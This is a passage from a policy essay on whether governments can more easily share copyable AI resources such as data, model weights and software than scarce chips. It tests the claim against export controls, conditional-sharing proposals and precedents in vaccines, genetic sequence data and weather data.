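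A chip maker that gives away software that runs well only on its own chips is likely to sell more of them. The more recipients use the software, the more the firm benefits, and the users gain too. Competing chip makers lose, and users may lose later if moving to other chips means rewriting their programs. If the software ran equally well on every chip, the firm would have much less reason to give it away.

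**Defensive security tools.** A program that finds and repairs software flaws also protects people other than its user, since criminals often use hijacked computers in one country to attack another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists risks that no single state can manage, such as illicit use of technology by international criminal groups, among the reasons rivals cooperate, and says that a leading state may share technology unilaterally if this serves its own interests. But the same program can also find flaws for an attacker. A state that spies on its rivals' networks also loses access when those rivals repair them, and it may value that access more than it would admit.

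The table sets out what each giver stands to lose when it shares without payment.

| Resource | What the giver loses | To whom | Non-zero-sum between giver and recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech data for a little-served language | Possible licence fees | Firms that build speech products | Yes |
| Weather data | Sales of data; in wartime, a military advantage | Private forecasters; an enemy | Yes in peacetime, much less in war |
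| Health data | A head start for domestic researchers and firms | Foreign drug and software companies | Yes, with some commercial rivalry |
| Last year's open weights | Almost nothing | Nobody in particular | Yes |
| Unreleased frontier weights | Sales, technical lead, military edge | Competing developers and rival states | Yes between allies, close to zero-sum between military rivals |
| Software tuned to one firm's chips | Little, if the giver sells the chips | Nobody, as long as it runs only on those chips | Yes, though other chip makers lose |
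| Defensive security tools | Access for its spies; some control over attack methods | States that it spies on; attackers who adapt the tools | Mostly yes |
| Chips | The use of the chips, unless they were idle | The recipient | Yes in total, but the giver loses unless it is paid |

### Chips are scarce without being strictly zero-sum

The last row may look surprising, since a chip is the standard example of a rival good. In the worked example, the giver gives up a use worth 8 and the recipient gains 10, so moving the chip increases the total even before counting the giver's side benefit. The giver would still lose by giving the chip away for free. If the giver does not mind the recipient's gain, any price between 5.1 and 10 leaves both better off. If r is 0.29, the giver wants at least 6.2, assuming that each unit paid reduces the recipient's gain by one. Most countries get their chips through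 this kind of trade.

The value of v also changes from hour to hour. A data centre that is busy at noon may have idle chips at night, and lending an idle chip costs its owner only electricity and wear. Until the owner needs the chips again, v is close to zero and compute is almost as easy to share as a file.

The effect of one country's chip purchases on other countries also depends on the period considered. Factories can make only so many advanced chips this year, and a new factory takes several years to build. If the world makes 1,000 chips this year and one country buys 600, 400 remain for everyone else. Over five years, the same orders may help pay for new factories. If annual output then reaches 2,000 and the shares stay the same, the first country gets 1,200 and the others get 800, both twice as many as before.

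Whether everyone gains when the number of chips doubles depends on what they want the chips for. Hospitals that use them to read scans can read twice as many. But two armies that care only about which of them has more still have 60% and 40%. Mosher's percentages apply here because no amount of new production can raise both shares. A race for the larger share of compute is therefore zero-sum. A race to own the best model is zero-sum for the same reason, although anyone can copy the model.

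Payment compensates for the lost use of a chip more easily than for a rival's military gain. The seller collects the price while its whole country bears the risk, so its government may want to prevent a sale that the buyer and seller both want, as with the American export controls on chips for China.

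## Why agreement may be easier than over chips, premise by premise

A government may have good reasons to withhold even a resource that it can copy, so the hopeful claim about sharing works best as a comparison. It holds that governments will agree to share training data, model weights and software more easily than chips. The argument for it has five premises:

1. A government that shares a copyable resource keeps it.
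2. Nobody has to decide how much of it each country gets.
3. Extra copies cost little public money.
4. A few willing parties can start without everyone's consent.
5. Givers gain users, influence over technical standards and goodwill.

The premises that the giver keeps the original and that nothing has to be divided follow almost directly from the definition of a non-rival good, and market prices support the premise about cost. The premises about willing parties and the giver's gains rest on reasoning and examples. None of this evidence measures how readily governments agree, which is what the conclusion is about. The argument also depends on the assumption that sharing a file has no drawback that sharing chips avoids. This is its weakest part, because a state can take back computing power it has lent but not a file it has shared.

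### The giver keeps the original

A country that gives away chips has fewer for its own developers. Dennis and colleagues warn that moving scarce inputs away from leading developers could slow frontier progress and delay advances that would also have reached poorer countries. Some researchers would welcome a slower pace because it leaves more time for safety work. Publishing a dataset leaves leading developers with as many chips as before, so a government can do it without deciding whether slower progress would be bad.

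A government that shares a copy is no longer the sole owner, and in the earlier payoff example a rival's gain was enough to make it refuse. Defenders of the premise can answer that chips strengthen a rival too, and that the giver also loses the use of them. This answer works only when the chips and the copy are worth about the same to the rival. The weights of an unreleased frontier model would give a rival the finished result of an enormous training run, whereas a few thousand chips would give it only some of the means to attempt one. A government could therefore sensibly sell the chips but refuse to share the weights.

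Even rivals can share when the recipient's gain also protects the giver. The United States gives other governments, including China's, its tracking data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Dennis and colleagues cite this as a case where shared safety outweighed the difficulty of giving sensitive data to a state the United States does not trust.

### Nobody has to divide it

States that share a pool of chips need a rule for dividing it. Dennis and colleagues ask whether every state should get an equal share, whether shares should follow population, and whether the least developed countries should get more or get it sooner. They leave these questions open, but the answers greatly affect how many chips each country gets. If three countries with 100 million, 10 million and 1 million people share 111,000 chips, equal shares give each country 37,000, while shares by population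 give them 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000. A dataset can be copied, so each country gets all of it under any rule.

American export controls show how unstable such decisions can be. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups: eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips with few limits, countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, were largely shut out, and most others faced a national ceiling. In April the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within earlier limits. In May it dropped the Biden rule, just before companies had to comply. By August it was ready to grant H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China if the government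 received 25%, and the regulation that followed in January 2026 limited China to half the volume sold to American customers.

Few states that lead in AI want to give chips away. They value accumulating chips and controlling who gets them, so Dennis and colleagues expect that buying chips for other governments, or subsidising their purchases, will often conflict with these states' incentives. The researchers consider a shared pool or subsidised cloud computing more feasible. They also describe a shift towards "AI resource nationalism", in which states treat the inputs to AI as strategic assets.

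Critics can reply that copying only moves the dispute, since members of a data pool still have to decide which languages to record first and recipients of a model still need chips to run it. Choosing languages is easier than dividing chips, because a member that dislikes the common plan can pay for its own recordings without taking anything from the others. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that using a trained model takes little computing power compared with building it. The paper gives this as a reason to expect dangerous capabilities to spread, but it also means that a recipient needs far fewer chips than the developer did. This advantage is smaller for models that do better on mathematics and reasoning when they use more computing power for each answer.

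### Extra copies are cheap

Rich countries' record on foreign aid suggests why low cost matters. The United Nations asks them to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of the 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded that target. Dennis and colleagues expect this record to make poorer countries sceptical of promises to share AI.

The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, an American initiative, pledged $100 million to build skills and widen access to AI in developing countries. At the server price used earlier, that sum would buy about 285 machines with eight advanced chips each, fewer than three for each of 100 countries. Copying a one-terabyte model for all 100 countries would cost about $9,000.

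These sums leave out the cost of producing the first copy. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that leading developers may spend as much as $1 billion on compute for a single training run by 2027. If a government had to build or buy such a model before giving it away, the gift would cost more than most donations of chips. The premise therefore holds for resources that already exist or that somebody will produce anyway. That still covers a lot, including government records, publicly funded research and models that newer ones have replaced.

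Cheap copying also does not remove the recipient's costs. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate use of a leading commercial model through its API cost about $18 a month at late-2024 prices, which was 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, and a downloaded model has no access fee, but someone still has to pay for the machine that runs it.

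### A few willing parties can start

Three culture ministries can pool their speech recordings by signing a contract, but sharing advanced chips depends on companies and states that may not want to take part. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how few suppliers there are. In 2020 TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips to other firms' designs, and it relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. If Kenya and Norway wanted to build a joint pool of Nvidia's best chips, they would need Nvidia to supply them and the US government not to block the sale.

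However, willing parties can share only what they hold. Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and trained models as easy to share and hard to control, but they rate the supply of trained models as highly concentrated, since only tens of organisations work at the frontier. The three ministries can publish their recordings but not a frontier model that belongs to an American company.

Agreements that involve chips can also start small. Trager and colleagues suggest that a few states could begin an international scheme to regulate AI and admit others later, and that this smaller club might encourage a wider group to agree. Their scheme relies on the threat of losing trade, so the founding members need markets that other states would not want to lose. A data pool has no such minimum size, so this premise still marks a real difference between sharing data and sharing chips.

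A small group that can start sharing without universal consent can also decide on its own what to release and under which licence, which is a drawback for those who were not consulted. Dennis and colleagues report a United Nations finding that, of seven recent international initiatives on AI governance, the G7 countries had joined all and 118 countries had joined none. Being left out may hardly matter for speech recordings, but a dangerous model would affect countries that had no say in its release.

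### What the giver gets in return

People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, according to company figures that Dennis and colleagues cite. Developers who build on a model learn its tools and file formats, which gives its maker some influence over how others work. China's Global AI Governance Initiative names "shared benefits" as one of its three principles. Dennis and colleagues take this as evidence that leading states see the strategic value of sharing.

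Leading states can get these rewards from chips and cloud services too, perhaps more securely. A hospital that runs its records on a donor's cloud will find it expensive to leave, whereas a developer can replace one downloaded model with another fairly easily. Much of the gain from an open model may also go to the company that made it rather than the government that encouraged its release. Download figures measure how far a model has spread, but not whether any government became friendlier or adopted a standard because of it.

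The premise is more persuasive for countries that have few chips to offer. Switzerland would have to buy advanced chips abroad before it could give them away, but its universities could still offer Apertus. The United States and China have both kinds of resource, so they can choose whichever serves them better.

### What a lender can demand

A state that wants something in return for sharing can threaten to withdraw cloud computing, but it can't make the same threat about a file it has already handed over.

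An invented example shows the difference. A leading state wants a recipient country to pass an AI safety law and keep it. The recipient loses 4 units a year if it keeps the law and gains 10 if it uses the leading state's AI. The table shows the recipient's result in the second year, after it has received the first year's benefit, assuming it cannot get equally good AI elsewhere.

| What the leading state provides | Recipient keeps the law | Recipient repeals the law |
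|---|---|---|
| Cloud access, renewed each year | 6 | 0 |
| One file, useful for years | 6 | 10 |
| A new file each year; last year's is now worth 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A new file each year; last year's is now worth 8 | 6 | 8 |

With cloud access, the recipient keeps the law in place because repealing it would mean losing the service. If it receives a single file instead, it does better to repeal the law and keep using the file. Regular new versions restore the giver's influence if old ones lose value quickly, but not if last year's model is almost as good as this year's. The giver also has to keep each new version private, since the recipient could otherwise download it without keeping its promise. A giver that chooses open release, the cheapest way to share, therefore gives up this influence.

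The giver could demand payment or a signature before it delivers the file. This works for things the recipient can do once, but not for commitments that must last for years, such as keeping a safety law in force or not building dangerous systems.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) examines what the United States could gain by sharing AI's benefits strategically. The United States could reward states that join a coalition for safe AI development. It could also offer rivals defensive technology in return for credible commitments to stop some high-risk projects, which would protect an American lead and leave time for safety work. Justen lists ways the United States could control what it shares. It could offer a model for one narrow purpose, or one that is one to three generations old. It could filter the model's answers, monitor or slow down the service, and cut off API access at any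 time. It could also limit shared compute so that recipients can run existing models but not train new ones.

Justen separates benefit-sharing from what he calls power-sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. He counts handing over frontier weights as power-sharing, but thinks power-sharing may still be necessary when the United States asks for a great sacrifice. If China gave up its most advanced AI projects in return for access that Washington could later withdraw, it might end up with neither the projects nor the access.

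A recipient therefore has to trust someone who provides a revocable benefit more than someone who hands over a file. Justen proposes several ways to build this trust, including international inspection, a record of kept promises, and small reversible steps by both sides. China might, for example, halt a programme at first without dismantling it. Both sides could also place something valuable with a neutral party, which would pass a defector's deposit to the other side. Justen warns that rewards for slowing down may encourage states to speed up first, so they have more to bargain with. He also doubts that ordinary guarantees would hold if AI made one country so powerful that it could break its promises with few consequences.

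### What conditional sharing requires

To make sharing conditional, states need a standard, a way to check who meets it, and something valuable to withhold from those who do not. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that combines these elements, modelled on existing international bodies for aviation, shipping and money-laundering controls. It would certify countries by checking whether their rules and enforcement met the agreed minimum, while national regulators would oversee the companies.

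Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries. In most sanctions regimes, each member is tempted to leave enforcement to the others. The proposal would address this by making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with uncertified states could lose its own certificate.

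Under their plan, the organisation or a separate body would share safe AI technologies and help developing countries monitor their own companies. But the threat behind the plan is losing access to markets and chips. An uncertified country could still download a public model and use it at home, although it might be unable to sell the resulting products abroad. Customs officers would have to find out which AI had contributed to a product, which seems much harder than counting chips in a shipment.

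Inspecting resources that can be copied is also more delicate than counting chips, because an inspector who sees training methods or weights may be able to copy them. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use monitoring to obtain frontier laboratories' secrets, and partly for this reason they leave direct contact with companies to national regulators.

Sastry and colleagues explain why conditional schemes so often rely on chips. They rate the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on how easy each is to detect, to keep from others and to measure, and on how concentrated its supply is. In their judgement, compute rates high on all four properties, data on none, and a trained model only on concentration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. The main reward for joining would be access to chips, and states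 without a certified system of AI regulation could not import the most advanced ones. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if progress in AI stopped depending on ever larger amounts of compute.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for an AI safety treaty and concludes that benefit sharing and trade are the most promising incentives for states to join. It cites research by Hoffman and others that found treaties more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. That finding is about how well treaties work, not how easily states sign them. An agreement to publish datasets might be easy to sign because it requires little of its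 members, but for the same reason it might not change what they do about dangerous AI.

The loss of leverage is a reason against sharing copyable resources only for some governments. A government that wants to help another country, or to spread a language dataset, loses nothing by being unable to take back what it shared. One that wants lasting commitments in return has reason to offer cloud time, which it can withdraw, even though a file would be far cheaper.

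### The five challenges to any sharing scheme

Dennis and colleagues identify five challenges for benefit sharing in general. It may be redundant, intractable or risky, and leading states may restrict it for strategic reasons or use it to coerce others. Non-rivalry eases some of these challenges and makes others worse.

**Redundancy.** Copying makes this problem worse, because goods that are easy to copy also spread without government help. Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models close to the frontier. If companies keep releasing such models, governments have nothing to negotiate over. An agreement to share what companies already give away would be easy to reach, but it would be little evidence that governments can agree on anything harder.

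An agreement is more useful for things that companies would not otherwise publish, such as training data or speech recordings in languages with few paying customers. It could also protect against companies deciding to stop releasing their models. Dennis and colleagues say the future of open models may depend on a competitive market, which rising development costs could undermine. Governments that want to rely on open models may therefore want a promise that releases will continue, or money to pay for them if companies stop.

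**Intractability.** Non-rivalry helps most with this premise. Dennis and colleagues trace the problem partly to costly transfers and unanswered questions about who should get what, and copying greatly reduces both. Copying also makes a promise easier to trust once the giver has carried it out, because a delivered file cannot be taken back. Recipients still need chips and skilled people, which copying does not supply.

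**Risk.** A provider that runs a model itself can monitor requests and refuse dangerous ones. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do this or recall the copies. Sharing through an API keeps that control but uses the provider's own chips. Copying can therefore make a resource cheaper to share but harder to share safely.

**Strategic restrictions.** Non-rivalry does little to reduce this challenge, because a state that fears a rival will not fear it less if the rival's copy cost little to make. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI capabilities matter most strategically. They suggest sharing systems without the capabilities most relevant to national security, but acknowledge that this could be difficult and that the remaining benefits might be limited.

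**Coercion.** A recipient that holds a file is much harder to coerce than one that depends on a service. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, and people there could do little except look for a way around the block. If a hospital keeps a model's weights on its own machines, no foreign supplier can switch the model off. The hospital may still depend on suppliers for updates, technical support and chips. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could impose new trade controls and then offer to relax them in return for concessions. A country that has the weights but must import the machines to run them would still be exposed to this pressure.

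## What earlier agreements on vaccines, genetic sequences and weather data show

Governments were bargaining over copyable goods long before AI, and the results give a rough test of the claim that such goods are easier to share than scarce ones. The Covid-19 pandemic is the closest comparison. From 2020, governments argued about sharing vaccine doses, which are rival because each protects one person, and vaccine designs, which any number of factories can use at once. They shared nearly two billion doses but very few designs. Weather services, however, have exchanged copyable data every day for decades.

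### Vaccine doses and vaccine recipes

In April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi and the vaccine research funder CEPI started COVAX, a scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines in bulk and distribute them worldwide. Donors paid for doses for 92 lower-income economies. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion to 146 economies. Low-income countries got about three-quarters of their doses through it, and Gavi credits it with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths.

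COVAX delivered vaccines late because doses are a rival good, meaning that a dose used in one country can't be used in another. Rich governments had signed contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had the money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government largely stopped exports until November.

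To ease this shortage by letting more manufacturers copy vaccines, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) in October 2020 to suspend much of TRIPS, its agreement on intellectual property, for Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. More than 100 countries eventually supported the proposal. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the pharmaceutical industry opposed it, arguing that patents were not what limited production and that a waiver would discourage companies from developing new vaccines. The United States, which had also opposed a waiver, began supporting one in May 2021, but only for vaccines. Because the WTO decides by consensus, a few opponents could delay it.

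The members settled on a much narrower text in June 2022. It allows developing countries, for five years, to let manufacturers use Covid-19 vaccine patents without the owners' consent and export any share of the output. TRIPS already allowed governments to override a patent in an emergency, so the main change concerned exports. The decision left out trade secrets, and members later failed to agree on extending it to treatments and tests. It also came too late. The Serum Institute had already stopped making its Covid-19 vaccine in December 2021 because it had more stock than orders. No government appears to have used the decision.

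In May 2020, the WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), to which companies and laboratories could voluntarily contribute patents, data and know-how. About 40 countries endorsed it. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea nonsense and dangerous. The pool received its first licence in November 2021, for an antibody test from Spain's public research council. The US National Institutes of Health added 11 technologies in 2022, and a Taiwanese company, Medigen, offered its vaccine in 2023. Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson contributed nothing. A few willing parties could start C-TAP without anyone else's permission, which fits the argument for copyable resources, but they did not own the vaccines that people wanted.

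### Why the recipe was hard to share

The companies stood to lose a lot of money. Pfizer earned about $37 billion in revenue from its Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. Sharing the recipe would have helped the recipients at Pfizer's expense, because Pfizer would no longer have been one of the few companies able to sell the product.

Pfizer was willing to license its Covid-19 pill, Paxlovid, when it could protect its best markets. In November 2021 it agreed to let generic manufacturers make the pill for 95 low- and middle-income countries. The agreement was with the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body that negotiates such licences. Customers in rich countries still had to buy from Pfizer. A pill is also much simpler to make than an mRNA vaccine, so a generic manufacturer could use the licence without much further help.

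Vaccine makers needed more than the patent. A patent is a public document, and Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic. In March 2021 scientists at Stanford University posted the genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine online. But the manufacturing process remained private, including how to mix the ingredients at scale, which suppliers were reliable, and how to tell early that a batch was going wrong. Some of this knowledge was in confidential files, and some was known only to experienced staff.

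Two Covid-19 vaccine projects show how much difference the original developer's help makes. In 2021 the WHO chose Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, as the centre of a programme to teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines. Moderna declined to help, so Afrigen and its academic partners worked from the published sequence and produced small laboratory batches in early 2022. That was quick for a team without the developer's help, but no vaccine from the programme reached patients during the pandemic. The Serum Institute of India, by contrast, licensed AstraZeneca's vaccine in June 2020 and received the technology directly from the company. India authorised the vaccine in January 2021, and Serum had made more than a billion doses by the end of that year.

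Factories copying a vaccine would have been short of materials even with complete instructions. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said in 2021 that the company's COVID-19 vaccine needed 280 materials and components from 19 countries, and that the supply of these limited output. More factories might have competed for the same supplies, at least until suppliers expanded.

Much of this applies to AI, but unevenly. A paper describing how to train a model resembles a patent, because its readers still have to discover whatever the developer left out. With model weights, however, a hospital can run a downloaded model without knowing how the developer made it. The missing know-how therefore matters most to countries that want to train their own models. Running a model still requires chips, just as making Pfizer's vaccine required 280 materials.

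The commercial obstacle applies more fully to AI, and it may be worse for open weights. Regulators and customs officers can limit the flow of cheap pills into rich markets, but a developer that published weights for 95 countries would in practice publish them for every country. To copy Pfizer's arrangement, it would have to keep the weights private and sell cheap access through an API, which means paying for the chips.

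### A levy on users of free genetic data

Genetic sequences can be copied and are easy to get, but countries argue about who should be paid for them. Biologists read the DNA of plants, animals and microbes and store it as text, which diplomats call digital sequence information. Three linked databases in the United States, Europe and Japan offer this text to everyone for free, and users make 34 million downloads a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026).

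Free access to genetic sequences weakened an earlier agreement on sharing benefits. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, and its Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, a company that wants a physical sample of a plant needs the country's permission and has to agree on how to share any benefits. Once someone has uploaded the plant's sequence, a company may no longer need the sample, so countries rich in wildlife feared losing their share.

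Governments found a compromise in 2022 and worked out its details at a conference in Cali, Colombia, in 2024. The sequences stay open and free, which the Convention on Biological Diversity lists among the aims of the system, and companies that make money from them should pay into a common fund. Nobody has to trace a medicine back to a particular sequence, because the payment depends on the size of the company. The Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) gives the rules. A company should contribute if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years:

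- total assets of $20 million;
- sales of $50 million;
- profit of $5 million.

The Cali Fund's suggested rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. A hypothetical cosmetics company with sales of $2 billion and a profit of $300 million would pay $3 million on its profit or $2 million on its revenue. The thresholds count total assets and sales, as Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI* explains, so the company might owe the same even if only one of its creams relied on sequence data. At least half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities, and the rest supports conservation in developing countries. Public databases and academic institutions do not have to pay.

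The fund's designers hoped for about $1 billion a year. A London School of Economics study, cited by Asianet Newsable, counted 21,690 potential contributors in 100 countries and estimated that they would provide $3.65 billion a year if they all paid. Another estimate, which allowed for uneven participation and different levels of use, was $929 million. By the end of 2025 the fund had received $1,000, from a British company called TierraViva AI, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). By 10 November 2026 five small companies had brought the total to $10,588, or about 0.001% of one year's target. The fund lacked the money to set up its own secretariat in 2025, so staff on loan from the convention did the work.

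Payment is voluntary, which explains much of the shortfall. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI points out in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Companies also fear paying twice, because countries such as Brazil and India have their own benefit-sharing laws. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation says the system overlaps with existing law and reflects a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against $1bn target* (2026) reports a calculation by Zero Carbon Analytics that the 15 largest drug companies could have paid $756 million on their 2025 results.

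Campaigners blame politics more than the fund's design. Climate Action Network's *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed* accuses rich countries of blocking mandatory payments in Cali. When governments met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, they confirmed the suggested rates but left several other rules to their next conference in 2028, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*. Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure, and new funds often start slowly. But no country has yet passed a law that encourages companies to pay, so they have little reason to start soon.

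The experience with genetic sequences is partly encouraging for AI. Governments and scientists have shared them on an enormous scale and kept access open through years of argument about money. Attempts to raise money from users afterwards have so far failed, because a company that already has the data risks nothing by not paying.

A country that published speech recordings for free and hoped AI developers would later contribute to their upkeep would probably face the same problem. It might also struggle to work out who is owed what. In the genetic databases, only 16% of sequences come with a country of origin, and downloads are anonymous. Compulsory payment would remove the competitive worry that Landry describes, but it would have to apply in the countries where the large developers are based. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, the Cali decision already covers some AI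 companies because its list of sectors includes AI services related to sequence data.

### Pathogen samples and sequences

Countries that hold virus samples have had more success when they bargained before handing them over, while they could still refuse to send them. Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. Four years later, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Manufacturers that receive samples through the WHO's network now sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in a pandemic, and companies that use the network contribute about $28 million a year.

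The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend this kind of bargain to other dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. Countries would share both quickly. In return, participating manufacturers would make a target of 20% of their output of vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, and donate at least half of that share. The assembly left the working details to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS). Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains.

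The hardest disputes are about pathogen sequences. Developed countries want people to be able to use them anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Nobody would then know which companies had used the data, so developing countries would be supplying it without any guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. Supporters of open access reasonably reply that in an outbreak, scientists need a new virus's sequence within days, and that a delay caused by a contract could lead to deaths everywhere, including in the country that supplied the virus.

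Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 and have met several times since. In September they discussed which laboratories and databases should take part and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that they reached no consensus, though delegates saw their positions moving closer. Ramakrishnan works for Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries' interests. On 13 November, after another two-week round, the negotiators recommitted to finishing in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left the WHO and is not taking part.

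The annex ties a copyable good to a scarce one, as many proposals for AI would. A country might offer health records for training in return for cheap access to the finished model. Its bargaining position is strongest while the records are still on its own servers, as Indonesia's was while the samples were in its freezers. The comparison is weaker in that few developers depend on any one country's data, whereas companies need new sequences urgently because a pandemic threatens their home countries too.

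### Weather data and the quarrel over selling it

The exchange of weather data is the best evidence that governments can keep sharing something that can be copied for decades. Since 1963 they have run the World Weather Watch through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which now has 193 members. National weather services exchange readings from more than 10,000 ground stations, about 1,000 sites that launch weather balloons, and thousands of ships and aircraft.

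Each national weather service needs data from the others. A forecast for Paris two days ahead depends on conditions over the Atlantic, and a forecast for next week depends on conditions across much of the globe. France could not measure all of this alone, and even satellites do not entirely replace balloons and ground stations. Yesterday's pressure readings are also of little use for tomorrow's forecast, whereas a rival might use a file of model weights for years. Countries therefore have to keep exchanging weather data, which gives each of them a continuing reason to stay on good terms with its partners.

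The arrangement nearly broke down over money in the early 1990s. The United States treated weather data as public property, available to anyone for the cost of copying it, and American companies built forecasting businesses on it. Many European weather services had to earn part of their budgets by selling data and forecasts. They worried that American companies would get European readings for free through the exchange and use them to win customers in Europe. Some services began to restrict what their data could be used for.

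The WMO's congress settled the dispute in 1995 with Resolution 40, which divided weather data into "essential" and "additional" data. Members have to exchange essential data, such as balloon measurements and regular readings from a basic network of ground stations, for free and without conditions. They may attach conditions to additional data, in particular to prevent its commercial re-export. Researchers and teachers can use both kinds for free. The compromise protected European weather services' data sales while letting forecasters keep receiving the data they depended on.

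In 2021 the congress replaced Resolution 40, and two similar resolutions on water and climate data, with a Unified Data Policy that covers seven fields, including oceans and the composition of the atmosphere. Members must exchange "core" data freely and should exchange "recommended" data. Commercial restrictions have weakened since then. The European Union now requires its members to publish much of their weather data for free reuse, and in October 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts opened its full catalogue of real-time forecasts.

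AI companies have already benefited from free weather data. Google DeepMind trained its forecasting model GraphCast, published in 2023, on 39 years of the European centre's reconstruction of past weather. Anyone may use that reconstruction for free, and it draws on observations from countries around the world. Google paid the weather services no levy, but they could study its published model, and several have since built their own AI forecasting systems.

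Sharing weather data freely has not been enough to ensure that all the needed observations are made. When the United Nations set up the Systematic Observations Financing Facility to close the gaps, the least developed countries and small island states were supplying less than a tenth of the basic observations that the WMO requires. Balloons and staff cost money every day, and a poor country receives only a small part of the benefit from its own readings. The facility, which began work in 2022, pays these countries to make observations, because free exchange depends on someone continuing to pay for new data.

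### Why the outcomes differed

| Resource | Rival? | Who controlled it | What its holders stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 doses through COVAX | Yes | Companies and the governments that had bought them | Protection for their own citizens | Nearly 2 billion doses, many of them late |
| WTO decision on vaccine patents | No | Companies | Sales | No known use |
| C-TAP | No | Mostly companies | Sales | A few licences, none from the leading vaccine makers |
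| Genetic sequences | No | Public databases | A claim to payment | 34 million downloads a year |
| Payments to the Cali Fund | Yes | Companies | Up to 1% of profit | $10,588 by November 2026 |
| Weather data | No | Public weather services | Some commercial income | Daily exchange among 193 members |

Whether something could be copied did not predict whether it was shared. Governments shared many of the scarce Covid-19 vaccine doses, while the designs, which could be copied, were mostly not shared. COVAX donors could buy doses at a price the manufacturers accepted, but nobody offered Pfizer or Moderna a price they would accept for their know-how. No government compared the sharing of doses and designs at the same level of funding, which would have been a fairer test.

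Public ownership is a much better predictor of sharing. Publicly funded scientists and agencies produced most of the weather data and sequences that circulate freely, and public institutes supplied most of what went into C-TAP. They had usually been paid before they shared anything, and many had a duty to publish. But these resources also had little commercial value when they were shared, and these few cases are not enough to separate the two effects. The history of the European weather services suggests that both matter, because they were public bodies but still restricted their data once they depended on selling it.

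The weather example therefore applies best to resources that public bodies already produce and that several countries need from one another. Speech recordings, crop-disease images and reports of AI accidents fit this description fairly well. The vaccine example is a better guide to frontier models, because private companies own them and have to recover the very large cost of producing the first copy. Governments also regard those models as strategic, and Powell's account of relative gains implies that this would make agreement even harder.

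### Whether sharing corrects an imbalance of power

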